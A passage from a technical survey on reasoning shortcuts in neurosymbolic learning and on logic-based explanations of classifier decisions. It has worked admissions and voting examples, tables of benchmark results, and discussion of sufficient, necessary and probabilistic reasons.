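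In one example, an image of a dog lies near the prototype for "dog", further from "cat" and "duck", and very far from "shark". When the rules require a correction, an ordinary network receives error signals of about the same size for all four animals. In the prototype network, the signal is about 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat", 0.25 for "duck" and 0.0005 for "shark", so unlikely classifications have little influence.

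The main test used sums of two digits that were either both even or both odd. This leaves many shortcuts, because an even digit is never paired with an odd one. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled one image of each digit and compared the prototypes with three other remedies. The first labelled every image of a 4 or a 9, the second rewarded the network for using all ten digits about equally often, and the third required it to reconstruct the image from its concepts. They tried each remedy with DeepProbLog, with the semantic loss and with Logic Tensor Networks, a system in which statements can be partly true. The scores are F1 scores for the digits, where 1 is perfect.

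| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Equal use of all digits | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Labels and equal use | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Only the prototypes worked with all three systems, and they needed ten labelled images. Combining labels with equal use worked just as well for two of the systems. Reconstruction did little by itself, which makes sense because a network that consistently swaps two digits can still redraw both.

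Some of the improvement comes from the labels rather than the prototypes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also trained an ordinary network on the same labelled images, plus more than 150 altered copies, before training it on the sums. This network scored 0.55 with DeepProbLog. In a second test with coloured shapes, the ordinary network scored 0.91 and the prototypes 0.94, compared with 0.25 without any concept labels. The prototypes need an example of almost every concept. When one shape or colour was missing from the labelled images, their score fell from 0.94 to 0.65, and when two were missing it fell to 0.42.

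The results on dashcam images were much weaker. With 126 images labelled for 21 concepts, the score rose from 0.08 to 0.16, but the standard deviations were 0.13 and 0.15, so the increase could easily be due to chance. The prototypes did reduce how much the network merged different concepts, from 0.82 to 0.35 on a scale where 0 means no merging, but an explanation based on concepts with a score of 0.16 would still be wrong most of the time.

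Belle helped develop a newer version, described in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026). A solver or generator first lists combinations of concepts that the rules allow. For a sum of 10, there are nine pairs, from 1 + 9 to 9 + 1. The method then compares the two images with the prototypes, gives the best-matching pairs the most weight, and trains the network towards the weighted average. The programmer does not have to design a new training objective for each problem.

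With one labelled image per digit, this method read 96% of digits correctly in the problem with even and odd pairs, compared with 27% for an earlier method that searched the allowed combinations without prototypes. In small sudoku puzzles with handwritten digits, labelled only as valid or invalid, this method read 99% correctly and the earlier one 32%. This method was about as accurate as Andolfi and Giunchiglia's prototypes, and each round of training took up to 50% less time.

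### Networks that disagree

If the labels are not enough to determine what a concept means, the system can at least report that the concept is uncertain. Ordinary systems rarely do this, and tend to assign very high confidence even to concepts they have learned incorrectly.

Marconato and colleagues describe a method called BEARS, which trains several networks, encourages them to find different shortcuts, and averages their outputs. In the "same or different" problem, one network might read a pair of images as 1 and 0, and another might read it as 0 and 1. Averaging gives each reading a probability of 50% but leaves the answer "different" at 100%. A user would learn that the digits certainly differ but that the system cannot determine which is the 1. In the driving example, the networks' outputs would differ on pedestrians and red lights but match on green lights, so the user would know which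 part of an explanation to doubt.

A single network usually cannot express this because most systems treat the concepts as independent once the image is known. If each digit is a 1 with probability 50%, independently of the other, both are 1 with probability 25%. The system would then give the wrong answer "same" a probability of 50%.

BEARS requires training five to ten networks instead of one, and it does not remove any shortcuts. In experiments, it exposed doubtful concepts better than other standard ways of estimating a network's uncertainty. It can reduce labelling, because people can label the concepts on which the networks disagree most. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

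### Checking the rules before training

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) describes a way to look for shortcuts before training. It treats the meanings of the network's outputs as unknowns in a puzzle. If the rules and examples allow only one solution, there are no shortcuts.

In one puzzle, four outputs should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3. The only information is that the first and last add up to 3, as do the middle two. If every output has a different meaning, there are eight solutions, seven of them shortcuts. Fixing the meaning of the second output as 1 leaves two solutions, and also fixing the first as 0 leaves only the right one.

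A quick test for shortcuts is to check whether any two concepts can be swapped without breaking the rules. If they can, there is a shortcut, but there may be one even if they can't. For example, suppose the rules require each of three outputs to be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two concepts breaks the rules, but (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) satisfy them just as (0, 1, 2) does. Ruling out all shortcuts is, in general, as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution.

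In practice, the check took less than 0.6 seconds on each of eight benchmark problems, with the search stopping at 10,000 shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues also tested a repair procedure that fixes the meaning of one output at a time until no shortcuts remain. These are five of the problems:

| Problem | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if all meanings differ | Meanings fixed in the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
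| Same or different | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A few sums of digits from 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sums of even or odd pairs | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Coloured shapes | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |

For the digit problems, fixing the meanings of one or two outputs is enough. For the shapes and the driving images, the procedure had to fix the meaning of every output, so people could not rely on the rules in place of any labels. The counts for the shapes and driving images may be too high, because the researchers used only a few made-up examples for each, and real data could rule out more meanings. The procedure failed on two of the other three problems, though fixing randomly chosen outputs usually worked on one of those two.

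### Changing how the rules guide training

A unique solution is useful only if training finds it. Takemura and Inoue (2026) argue in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* that whether it does depends on how the rules are connected to the network. They write the rules as a table of numbers with a column for each statement and its negation, and each network output corresponds to exactly one statement. When the outputs break a rule, the correction goes directly to the statements in that rule.

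In one experiment, Takemura and Inoue removed the labels from every image of a 6 and instead gave the system the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A system can satisfy this rule trivially by never recognising a 9 in an upside-down image. DeepProbLog mostly did this and recognised none of the 6s. Their method recognised 92.3% of them, and DeepStochLog, an existing system, did slightly better with 97.7%. On a second collection of handwritten digits, their method recognised 42.4% and DeepStochLog 56.6%.

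The other main experiment used the digits from 0 to 4 and started with four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. With these, Takemura and Inoue's method classified 41.1% of digits correctly. Adding 0 + 2 raised this to 68.3%, and adding 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 as well raised it to 99.5%. In principle, adding 0 + 2 is enough to identify every digit, because it fixes the 2, which in turn fixes the 3 and the 4. The errors that remained after adding it therefore came from the training, not from ambiguity in the rules.

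This is good evidence that extra examples help, but weaker evidence for the new design. The rules specify which digits make up each sum, which comes close to labelling the digits. For example, they specify that a pair with the sum 5 is a 2 followed by a 3. NeurASP, an older system, also reached about 99% with all seven sums, even when its rules contained only ordinary addition.

The comparison with DeepProbLog and DeepStochLog may also contain a mistake. The published percentages for DeepStochLog are 0.4, 0.4, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 as the number of sums grows. Those for NeurASP with ordinary addition are 41.0, 41.1, 91.5, 99.4 and 99.5. The first series is so close to the second divided by 100 that it looks like fractions printed as percentages. If so, DeepStochLog did about as well as the new method, and DeepProbLog's 0.2% should be about 20%.

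### When a language model writes the program

In all these systems, people write the rules and the network supplies the facts. A language model can instead write a whole probabilistic program from a description in ordinary English. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) describe one such approach, Wong and colleagues' Model Synthesis Architecture, in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

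A language model reads a description, such as the results of several matches in an unfamiliar sport, and a question about it. The model lists the relevant unknowns, the observations and the quantity in question. It then uses general knowledge, such as that stronger players usually win, to write a program that specifies how probable each combination of these is. Ordinary software runs the program and calculates the probability of each possible answer given the observations.

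For example, suppose the description is that Jamal beat Ana, and the question is whether Jamal is a strong player. The model might write a program with these assumptions:

- Each player is strong with probability 0.5, independently of the other.
- A strong player beats a weak one with probability 0.8.
- Two equally good players each win with probability 0.5.

The four combinations of strong and weak players each have probability 0.25 before the match. Jamal wins with probability 0.8 if only he is strong, 0.2 if only Ana is, and 0.5 in the other two cases. Given that he won, the probability that Jamal is strong is therefore (0.8 + 0.5)/(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 65%.

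Anyone who can read the program can see how the 65% follows from the three assumptions, and can change an assumption and run the program again. This offers more than a language model's own account of its reasoning, because the software used only these numbers to calculate the result.

### Training a model on the program's answers

Zhang and colleagues use such programs to train language models to answer directly. A language model invents scenarios and questions, then writes a program for each scenario in the probabilistic programming language Pyro. Running the programs produces a probability distribution for each question, and the researchers train a smaller language model to reproduce it. Answers range from 0 to 100. If the program gives 36 a probability of 5%, training pushes the model to output "36" with probability 5%.

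The data consist of 14,912 scenarios and 59,633 questions about sports, healthcare and general topics. The questions cover lasting qualities (such as a player's strength), conditions in a particular match, and comparisons between groups. For testing, the researchers held back whole patterns of evidence, such as "one person consistently wins but loses one match", so that a model could not succeed by memorizing similar scenarios.

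They trained two small open models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2 with 7 billion. On the new patterns, the trained Llama came much closer to the programs' answers than the original did, and it also beat the commercial model Gemini 3.1 Pro. Training on the full distributions worked better than training on their averages alone or on answers that Gemini gave without a program.

In a smaller test, the researchers edited one scenario in eight steps, each making a player named Jamal look stronger. Both the original and the trained model raised their estimates of his strength, but the original model's estimate levelled off towards the end. The trained model's estimate kept rising by 1–2% in each of the last two steps, in line with the program.

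These comparisons treat the programs' answers as correct, so a model can score badly either because it reasons badly or because it makes different but reasonable assumptions. In the example with Jamal and Ana, someone who assumes that only 20% of players are strong would correctly conclude that Jamal has about a 30% chance of being strong. That answer would count as an error of 35 points if the program assumes that 50% are.

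Zhang and colleagues have two kinds of evidence that do not depend on their own programs in this way. The trained models agreed more closely with human judgements about sports scenarios. They also did better on outside benchmarks, including one for estimating uncertain quantities and six with multiple-choice questions. Their stated probabilities were more reliable too, and the usual correction for overconfidence, which rescales a finished model's probabilities, did not account for all of this improvement.

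### Does the program explain the answer?

When software computes the answer by running the program, the program is also an explanation of that answer. It contains every assumption behind the 65%, so someone who disputes the result can find the assumption they disagree with.

This is no longer true of the models that Zhang and colleagues trained, which answer from the description alone and run no program. If a model answers 65 and a program written for the same description also gives 65%, the match shows that the answer is consistent with the program's assumptions, but not that the model used them. The program is now a surrogate for the model, and its fidelity has to be measured by comparing the two answers on many scenarios and checking whether both change in the same way when the description does. The test with Jamal's eight scenarios is a small step toward this. The semantic loss has the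 same weakness, since the rules shape the network during training but play no part in computing its answers.

Even a program that did compute the answer doesn't explain its own assumptions. The example program gives no reason for setting the share of strong players at 0.5, yet this choice affects the answer more than the match result does. Lowering the share to 0.2 reduces the answer from 65% to 30%, with every rule unchanged.

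The choice of variables also affects the result. Suppose the language model had added that luck alone decides three matches in ten. A strong player would then beat a weak one with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71, and the probability that Jamal is strong would be about 61%. A reader of the original program would not notice that luck was missing unless they thought of it themselves.

If someone asked the language model why it chose 0.5, it would generate its answer after the program, and the calculation would provide no evidence that the answer describes what produced the number. MYCIN's rule about tetracycline had a similar gap, but someone could ask the doctors who wrote the rule.

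Having the language model write several programs for the same description and comparing their answers is more informative. Zhang and colleagues did something similar as a check, and their programs' answers closely matched those of Wong and colleagues' published programs for the same scenarios. This suggests that the answers do not depend much on the details of one program, but it does not show that the programs' shared assumptions are right, especially as Zhang and colleagues modelled their procedure on Wong and colleagues'. Finding out whether half of all players are strong, or how often strong players lose to weak ones, would require data from real matches.

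## Exact reasons for the decisions of a trained classifier

A trained classifier may contain only numbers, with no rules or proofs to explain its decisions. But its decision function outputs only yes or no, so logic can describe it exactly. Shih and colleagues compile this function into a decision diagram and derive the reasons for each decision from the diagram.

### From probabilities to a rule

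The university admissions classifier is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent within each class. Its classes are "admit" and "reject", and before any features are known, the probability of "admit" is 30%. In the table, the false negative rate is the probability that someone in the "admit" class lacks the feature, and the false positive rate is the probability that someone in the "reject" class has it.

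| Feature | False negative rate | False positive rate | Having it multiplies the odds by | Lacking it multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work experience (W) | 0.04 | 0.10 | 9.6 | 0.044 |
| First application (F) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 0.375 |
| Entrance exam passed (E) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 2.67 | 0.706 |
| Good grades (G) | 0.03 | 0.11 | 8.82 | 0.034 |

The last two columns follow from the error rates. For work experience, 0.96/0.10 = 9.6 and 0.04/0.90 = 0.044. The classifier starts from odds of 0.30/0.70 = 0.429 and multiplies them by one number for each feature. An applicant with only work experience and good grades gets 0.429 × 9.6 × 0.375 × 0.706 × 8.82, or odds of about 9.6 to 1, which is a probability of 91% and above the threshold of 50%.

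Of the 16 possible applicants, the classifier admits six. They are exactly the applicants who have at least one of these combinations:

- work experience and good grades
- work experience, a first application and an exam pass
- a first application, an exam pass and good grades

This rule contains no probabilities, yet it never disagrees with the classifier.

### Sufficient and necessary reasons

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of an applicant's feature values that fixes the decision whatever the other features are. Take the applicant who has all four features. Work experience and good grades are enough for admission, because the probability is still 91% if the other two features are missing. Neither is enough alone, since the probability is 3.5% with only work experience and 4.3% with only good grades. The other two combinations in the rule are also sufficient reasons. W, F and E guarantee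 a probability of at least 56.4%, and F, E and G guarantee at least 61.1%, but removing any feature from either set allows a rejection. These three are the only sufficient reasons, because every other set that guarantees admission contains one of them.

Sufficient reasons have several names because two research teams started this line of work independently, according to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022). Shih and colleagues called them "PI-explanations", where PI stands for prime implicant, and the other team called them "abductive explanations".

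The applicant might also ask what would have led to a rejection. No single change would, because losing one feature always leaves at least one sufficient reason intact. Losing both W and F breaks all three, and the probability falls to 14.4%. "W or F" is therefore a necessary reason for the admission: the applicant has to keep at least one of the two. There are five necessary reasons:

- W or F
- W or E
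- W or G
- F or G
- E or G

"F or E" is not on the list, because an applicant who loses both still has work experience and good grades. In general, these sets are the smallest collections of features that include at least one feature from every sufficient reason, as *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) explains. The name "necessary reasons" comes from *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022), which shows that they are the same as the contrastive explanations in earlier work.

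Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, define the complete reason for a decision as all its sufficient reasons joined by "or". For the applicant with all four features, it is

(W and G) or (W and F and E) or (F and E and G)

Joining the five necessary reasons by "and" gives an equivalent formula. Here the complete reason is the same as the whole admission rule, but usually it covers less. For an applicant who has everything except a first application, it is just "W and G". Darwiche and Hirth reserve "because" for cases like this, with only one sufficient reason. They also define "even if". For example, the applicant with all four features would be admitted even if their grades were poor, because of W, F and E.

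The reasons can also reveal bias. Suppose the university must not consider whether someone has applied before. A decision is biased if changing only protected features could reverse it, and Darwiche and Hirth prove that this happens exactly when every sufficient reason contains a protected feature. The admission of the applicant with all four features is unbiased, since "W and G" does not contain F. But F appears in the other two reasons, which proves that the classifier is biased against somebody. For example, among applicants with work experience, an exam pass and poor grades, it admits those applying for the first time (56.4%) and rejects the others (12.2%).

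### Building the diagram

The compilation algorithm is based on a 2003 method by Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche. It adds one feature at a time as a question. Each answer leaves a smaller naive Bayes classifier for the other features, with a new starting probability. If two such classifiers would always make the same decisions, the algorithm merges them.

In the admissions example, an applicant with work experience who has applied before has a probability of 61% at that point. An applicant with work experience and a first application who failed the exam has 91%, and one without work experience who is applying for the first time and passed has 15%. Despite these differences, the classifier will admit each of them exactly if their grades are good, so all three can share one question about grades. A full tree for four features has 15 questions, but the merged diagram has only six:

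| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Work experience? | Go to 2 | Go to 3 |
| 2. First application? | Go to 4 | Go to 6 |
| 3. First application? | Go to 5 | Reject |
| 4. Exam passed? | Admit | Go to 6 |
| 5. Exam passed? | Go to 6 | Reject |
| 6. Good grades? | Admit | Reject |

The path through the diagram can be a poor explanation because it may include answers that the decision doesn't depend on. A first-time applicant with work experience, good grades and a failed exam answers four questions, but work experience and good grades alone guarantee admission. Marques-Silva notes that the explanations decision trees provide can also contain any amount of redundancy, although people often consider the trees readable without further explanation.

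Darwiche and Hirth find the complete reason in two steps, starting from a circuit for the decision function. In the example, the circuit's first split is

(W and (G or (F and E))) or (not W and (F and E and G))

The first step adds the case where the conditions on both sides hold and W therefore doesn't matter, which here is "F and E and G". The second step deletes everything that is false of the applicant. For the applicant with all four features, this removes the "not W" side and leaves the complete reason given above. Without the first step, the sufficient reason "F and E and G" would have been lost. The computer repeats both steps at every split, and the total time is proportional to the size of the circuit, even if the decision has exponentially many sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Hirth point out that Shih and colleagues' procedure for listing reasons could miss some, which matters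 for a bias test that has to examine them all.

### How hard compilation is

For a naive Bayes classifier with n features, each with at most b values, the size of the diagram is at most proportional to b^(n/2). With yes-or-no features, there are up to 2^i sets of answers after i questions, so at first the diagram can double in width with each question. Merging limits the width later, because the smaller classifiers left after i questions differ only in their starting probability. Each of the 2^(n−i) ways to answer the remaining questions switches from "reject" to "admit" at one particular starting probability, so these classifiers can behave in at most 2^(n−i) + 1 different ways. The diagram is therefore widest around the middle.

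This is far better than listing all 2^n inputs, but it is still exponential. Shih and colleagues prove that compiling naive Bayes classifiers is NP-hard, so a method that is fast for all of them is unlikely to exist. Their proof uses the problem of dividing whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. They start from even odds and turn each number into a feature, which adds the number to the logarithm of the odds if present and subtracts it if absent. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, two of the eight inputs give a probability of exactly 50%, because 1 + 2 = 3. Only three inputs are above 50%, whereas exactly half would be if no equal division existed. Counting the inputs above the threshold is easy once the diagram exists, so a fast compiler would also solve the division problem, which is known to be hard.

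In 2018, Shih and colleagues tried the method on 16 key votes in the US House of Representatives. A naive Bayes classifier predicted members' parties from these votes with 91.0% accuracy, and its diagram had 630 nodes. They found 30 sufficient reasons for the classifier's decision about one Republican. The two shortest contained nine votes each. One of these consisted of four yes votes, including one for aid to El Salvador, and five no votes, including one on the MX missile. No decision by this classifier had a reason with fewer than nine votes.

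Part of the length is there because a sufficient reason has to guarantee the prediction however the member votes on everything it leaves out. The same Republican had voted yes seven times, and the classifier would have made the same prediction with only three of those yes votes, provided that all the no votes stayed the same. Those three yes votes would be a sufficient reason only if the prediction also held whatever the other votes were.

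### One reason without a diagram

Finding a single reason for a naive Bayes classifier's decision does not require compiling the classifier. In *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) start from the worst case and add the most influential features first. An applicant with none of the four features has odds of about 1 to 5,900. Good grades multiply the odds by 262, work experience by 216, a first application by 9 and an exam pass by 4. Adding good grades brings the odds to about 1 to 22, and then adding work experience brings them to 9.6 to 1, above the threshold. "W and G" is therefore a shortest sufficient reason. Sorting the features by influence is the slowest part of the method.

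Marques-Silva and colleagues tested this on classifiers for 37 datasets. Finding one reason took less than a millisecond. Shih and colleagues' compiler finished only 9 of the 37 within limits of two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory. However, the comparison required converting all features to yes-or-no ones, which may have made the compiler's task harder.

The new method can also list further reasons for a decision one after another. In the tests, decisions had about 29,000 reasons on average, and some had at least a million, which was where the researchers stopped counting. These lists are too long for a person to read, but a compiled diagram is still useful because a computer can use it to check a decision for bias or to find what all the reasons have in common.

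### Larger networks and more than two classes

Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, extend compilation to classifiers with more than two classes and make it much faster for networks with arbitrary structure. Their algorithm arranges the features in a feature tree, which follows the structure of the network. At many places in the tree, a few hidden variables separate the features the algorithm has already read, u, from the remaining ones, v. If s stands for the values of the separating variables, the difference between the probabilities of two classes is

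P(class 1, u, v) − P(class 2, u, v) = Σₛ [P(class 1, u, s) − P(class 2, u, s)] × P(v given s)

The expression in square brackets does not involve v. If it is zero or negative for every s, the whole sum is too, so class 1 cannot beat class 2 whatever values the remaining features take. The algorithm can then rule out class 1 without trying any combinations of those values.

Zhang and Darwiche compared their algorithm with the previous best one, from 2019, on 554 problems from five networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. The new algorithm solved 492 and the old one 166. On one problem with 22 yes-or-no features, and so about 4.2 million possible inputs, the time fell from 24,374 seconds to 30. The improvement varied a lot, and on another problem from the same network the time fell from 26,614 seconds to 1,936. All 554 problems had two classes because the older algorithm could not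 handle more. The new algorithm's worst-case time is still exponential.

Their example with three classes is a made-up network that diagnoses a disease as type 0, 1 or 2. It uses blood pressure and heart rate, each of which can be low, normal or high, and a CT scan, which is positive or negative. A patient with high blood pressure, a normal heart rate and a positive scan gets a diagnosis of type 2. The complete reason is

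blood pressure is high, and (heart rate is normal or the scan is positive)

"Blood pressure is high" is therefore a necessary reason, but not every way of breaking it changes the diagnosis. The diagnosis would change if blood pressure were normal, but it would still be type 2 if blood pressure were low. As Darwiche and Ji explain, breaking a necessary reason is certain to change the decision only if each of its features has two values. Otherwise, at least one way of breaking it changes the decision, but the reason does not show which.

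*A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023) introduced general reasons to solve this problem. They can mention several values of a feature at once, as long as the patient's own value is among them. In the disease example, there are two general sufficient reasons:

- Blood pressure is low or high, and heart rate is normal or high.
- Blood pressure is high, and the scan is positive.

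There are also two general necessary reasons:

- Blood pressure is low or high.
- The scan is positive, or heart rate is normal or high.

Violating either necessary reason, in any way, changes the diagnosis. The patient can now see that the blood pressure would have to be normal, not just different.

With three classes, the patient may also want to know why the diagnosis was not type 0. Zhang and Darwiche answer this by treating "not type 0" as a class and finding its general necessary reasons. One is "blood pressure is low or high, or the scan is positive", so normal blood pressure and a negative scan together would lead to type 0. Normal blood pressure alone would not break any of the reasons for "not type 0", so it would change the diagnosis to type 1.

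### What the threshold hides

A sufficient reason only has to account for the yes-or-no decision, so it can cover people about whom the classifier is much less sure than it is about the applicant who asked. For example, "W, F and E" is a reason for admitting the applicant with all four features, about whom the classifier is 99.7% sure, but it also covers someone about whom it is only 56.4% sure. The reasons also depend on the threshold, so if the university raised it to 60%, "W, F and E" would no longer guarantee admission.

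*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) proposes reporting the lowest confidence that a reason guarantees. In the admissions example, this is 91% for "W and G", 61% for "F, E and G" and 56% for "W, F and E", so the shortest reason is also the strongest. The paper also lets the user demand a minimum confidence. If an applicant asked for at least 95%, "W and G" would not be enough, but adding F would raise the guarantee to 98.9%, and adding E instead would raise it to 97.3%.

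Chagas and colleagues tested the idea on boosted trees, classifiers that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Their method starts with all the features of a case and tries to remove them one at a time. Each time, a solver checks whether any input that matches the remaining features would get a different class or too low a confidence. If so, the feature stays. Ordinary sufficient reasons often guaranteed much less confidence than the classifier had in the original case. The new reasons guaranteed more and were only slightly longer. Both guarantees concern the classifier's own confidence, so they are of little use if the classifier is overconfident.

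### Long reasons

A reason with nine votes out of 16 is hard to take in, and finding a shorter one may be impossible or very slow. Darwiche and Ji note that finding a shortest sufficient reason is hard even for decision trees. Necessary reasons are often more manageable. In a decision tree with yes-or-no or multi-valued features, a decision has at most as many necessary reasons as the tree has end points with a different class, and Darwiche and Ji's algorithm can list the shortest ones quickly. Necessary reasons may also be more useful to someone who wants a different decision next time. Sufficient reasons can also be shortened by requiring them to hold with high probability rather than with certainty.

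### Impossible combinations

Sufficient reasons also have to hold for inputs that cannot occur. Suppose the university allows only applicants with good grades to take the entrance exam, so nobody with poor grades can pass it. The reason "W, F and E" includes F only to cover applicants who pass the exam with poor grades. Anyone with work experience and an exam pass must have good grades, and so will be admitted whether or not they have applied before.

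Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, solve this by ignoring impossible inputs. A set of feature values counts as sufficient if every input that matches it either gets the same decision or breaks a constraint. The decision on the applicant with all four features then has three sufficient reasons: "W and G", "W and E", and "F and E". They prove that the reasons never get longer this way, since each original reason contains one of the new ones. By contrast, treating impossible inputs as rejections never shortens the reasons for an admission and can lengthen them.

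Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, argue that ignoring impossible inputs is not enough. Doing so makes "W and E" a correct reason, but the exam pass matters here only because it implies good grades, and "W and G" already covers everyone with work experience and an exam pass. Their method drops a reason if another covers all the same possible applicants and more, which leaves "W and G" and "F and E".

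Cooper and Amgoud's method can greatly reduce the number of reasons. In another of their examples, a classifier looks only at its last feature, and a constraint makes that feature true exactly when about half or more of the others are. With 21 features, each set of ten from the other 20 would count as a sufficient reason, giving 184,756 reasons in addition to the last feature. Their method keeps only the last feature.

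Cooper and Amgoud's reasons take more computation than ordinary sufficient reasons. Checking an ordinary sufficient reason means ruling out any input that matches it but gets a different decision. Checking one of theirs also means ruling out any other valid reason with wider coverage, which puts the problem in a harder complexity class. They therefore also define versions based only on a sample of inputs, such as the training data. These are fast to compute and work even if nobody can inspect the classifier, but they can contradict each other. For example, in a sample without a platypus, "it feeds its young milk" could explain why a mouse is a mammal, and "it lays eggs" could explain why an eagle is not. A platypus does both, so the two explanations together would make it both a mammal and not a mammal.

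All these methods need someone to state constraints that hold without exception. If any applicants with poor grades took the exam and passed, however few, they would be possible inputs, and "W and E" would no longer be a sufficient reason.

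## Reasons that hold with a stated probability

Sufficient reasons are often long because they allow no exceptions. Reasons that allow a few exceptions can be shorter, but people who use them need to know how common the exceptions are. There are two usual ways to measure this.

### Same-decision probability and expected prediction

Take the admissions applicant who has all four features, and suppose someone knows only about the work experience (W). The other three features could have eight combinations of values. The same-decision probability is the total probability of the combinations that lead to the same decision as the applicant's real features. The expected prediction is the classifier's average output over all eight. In symbols,

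same-decision probability = Σₘ P(m given z) × [decision for z and m = decision for x]

expected prediction = Σₘ P(m given z) × f(z, m)

where x is the whole applicant, z is the known part, m runs over the possible values of the unknown features, and f is the classifier's probability of admission. The square brackets stand for 1 if the equation inside them is true and 0 if it is false.

Both measures need a distribution for the unknown features. The admissions classifier contains one, because its error rates imply how often each combination of features occurs. Of the applicants with work experience (W), the classifier admits the 80.2% who also have good grades (G) and the 1.2% who have poor grades but are first-time applicants (F) and passed the exam (E). It rejects the remaining 18.6%, so the same-decision probability of W is 81.4%.

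The expected prediction is easier to calculate here, because averaging the classifier's output over its own distribution gives the probability it would compute from W alone. The odds are 0.429 × 9.6, or about 4.1 to 1, a probability of 80.4%.

| Known features | Same-decision probability | Expected prediction | Lowest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 81.4% | 80.4% | 3.5% |
| G | 79.5% | 79.1% | 4.3% |
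| W and G | 100% | 97.3% | 91% |
| W, F and E | 100% | 97.5% | 56% |

The same-decision probability ignores how confident the classifier is. An applicant at 51% counts as much as one at 99%, so the last two rows get the same score. The expected prediction accounts for confidence but ignores the threshold. An expected prediction of 80% could mean that every matching applicant gets 80% and is admitted, or that four in five get 100% and the fifth gets 0% and is rejected. Because it is an average, it can also hide low predictions. It ranks "W, F and E" slightly above "W and G", even though "W, F and E" has a much lower minimum in the last column.

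The results also depend on the distribution. If all eight combinations are equally likely, W leads to admission in five of them, so its same-decision probability falls from 81.4% to 62.5%. The uniform distribution makes poor grades as common as good ones, which is far from true of applicants with work experience. Stating that "this reason holds with probability 95%" is therefore incomplete without specifying which people or inputs the 95% refers to.

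### Searching for a short reason

*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) treats choosing an explanation as an optimisation problem. The user sets k, the maximum number of features. For a positive decision, the method looks for the set of at most k of the input's feature values that gives the highest expected prediction. If several sets tie, it picks the one whose values occur together most often.

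They chose the expected prediction because it reflects confidence and is easier to compute. Computing a same-decision probability exactly is NP-hard even when both the classifier and the distribution are naive Bayes models. Computing the expected prediction takes linear time for a forest of decision trees if a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products, represents the distribution of the features.

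A high expected prediction also guarantees a certain same-decision probability. Let T be the threshold, EP the expected prediction, SDP the same-decision probability, and U the highest output that any matching input can get. Inputs above the threshold contribute at most U each to the average, and inputs below it contribute less than T. So

EP ≤ U × SDP + T × (1 − SDP)

and rearranging gives

SDP ≥ (EP − T) / (U − T)

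For W alone, this is (0.804 − 0.5)/(0.997 − 0.5), or 61%. The true figure is 81.4%, so the bound is correct but cautious.

Wang and colleagues use beam search to find good sets. It starts with no features, tries adding each one, and keeps the best few sets. It then tries adding another feature to each of those, and repeats this until it reaches the limit of k features. In the admissions example, keeping only one set at each step is enough. The search first picks W, which has the highest expected prediction of any single feature, and then adds G. An image of 784 pixels has far too many sets of 30 pixels to try them all, but a beam search that stops at 30 pixels and keeps five sets at each step needs at most about 118,000 evaluations.

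The method tends to include as many features as k allows. With k = 3, it would explain the admission by W, F and G, even though W and G already settle the decision, because adding F raises the expected prediction from 97.3% to 99.2%. A user who wants the shortest adequate reason has to compare the results for different values of k, which the search produces along the way.

### Why Anchors overstated its reasons

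Wang and colleagues compared their method with Anchors, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2018. Anchors also looks for a few feature values that make the decision probable, but it needs neither access to the classifier's internals nor a model of the data. It fixes some of the input's features, alters the others at random, and counts how often the classifier's decision stays the same. It keeps adding features until this share, called the precision, reaches a target set by the user. It can always reach the target by fixing every feature, but the explanation is not guaranteed to be short.

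The test used images of handwritten 3s and 5s, with each pixel either black or white. Wang and colleagues set the target for Anchors at 95%. They then completed the explanations with 10,000 samples from a probabilistic circuit trained on the images. The averages for 50 images were:

| Method | Same-decision probability |
|---|---|
| Anchors, target 95% | 66% |
| New method, as many pixels as Anchors | 86% |
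| New method, 10 pixels | 99% |
| New method, 20 pixels | 100% after rounding |

The new method mostly chose pixels in the upper half of the image, which makes sense because 3s and 5s have similar lower halves. Some of the chosen pixels were black, in places where the other digit would have a white stroke.

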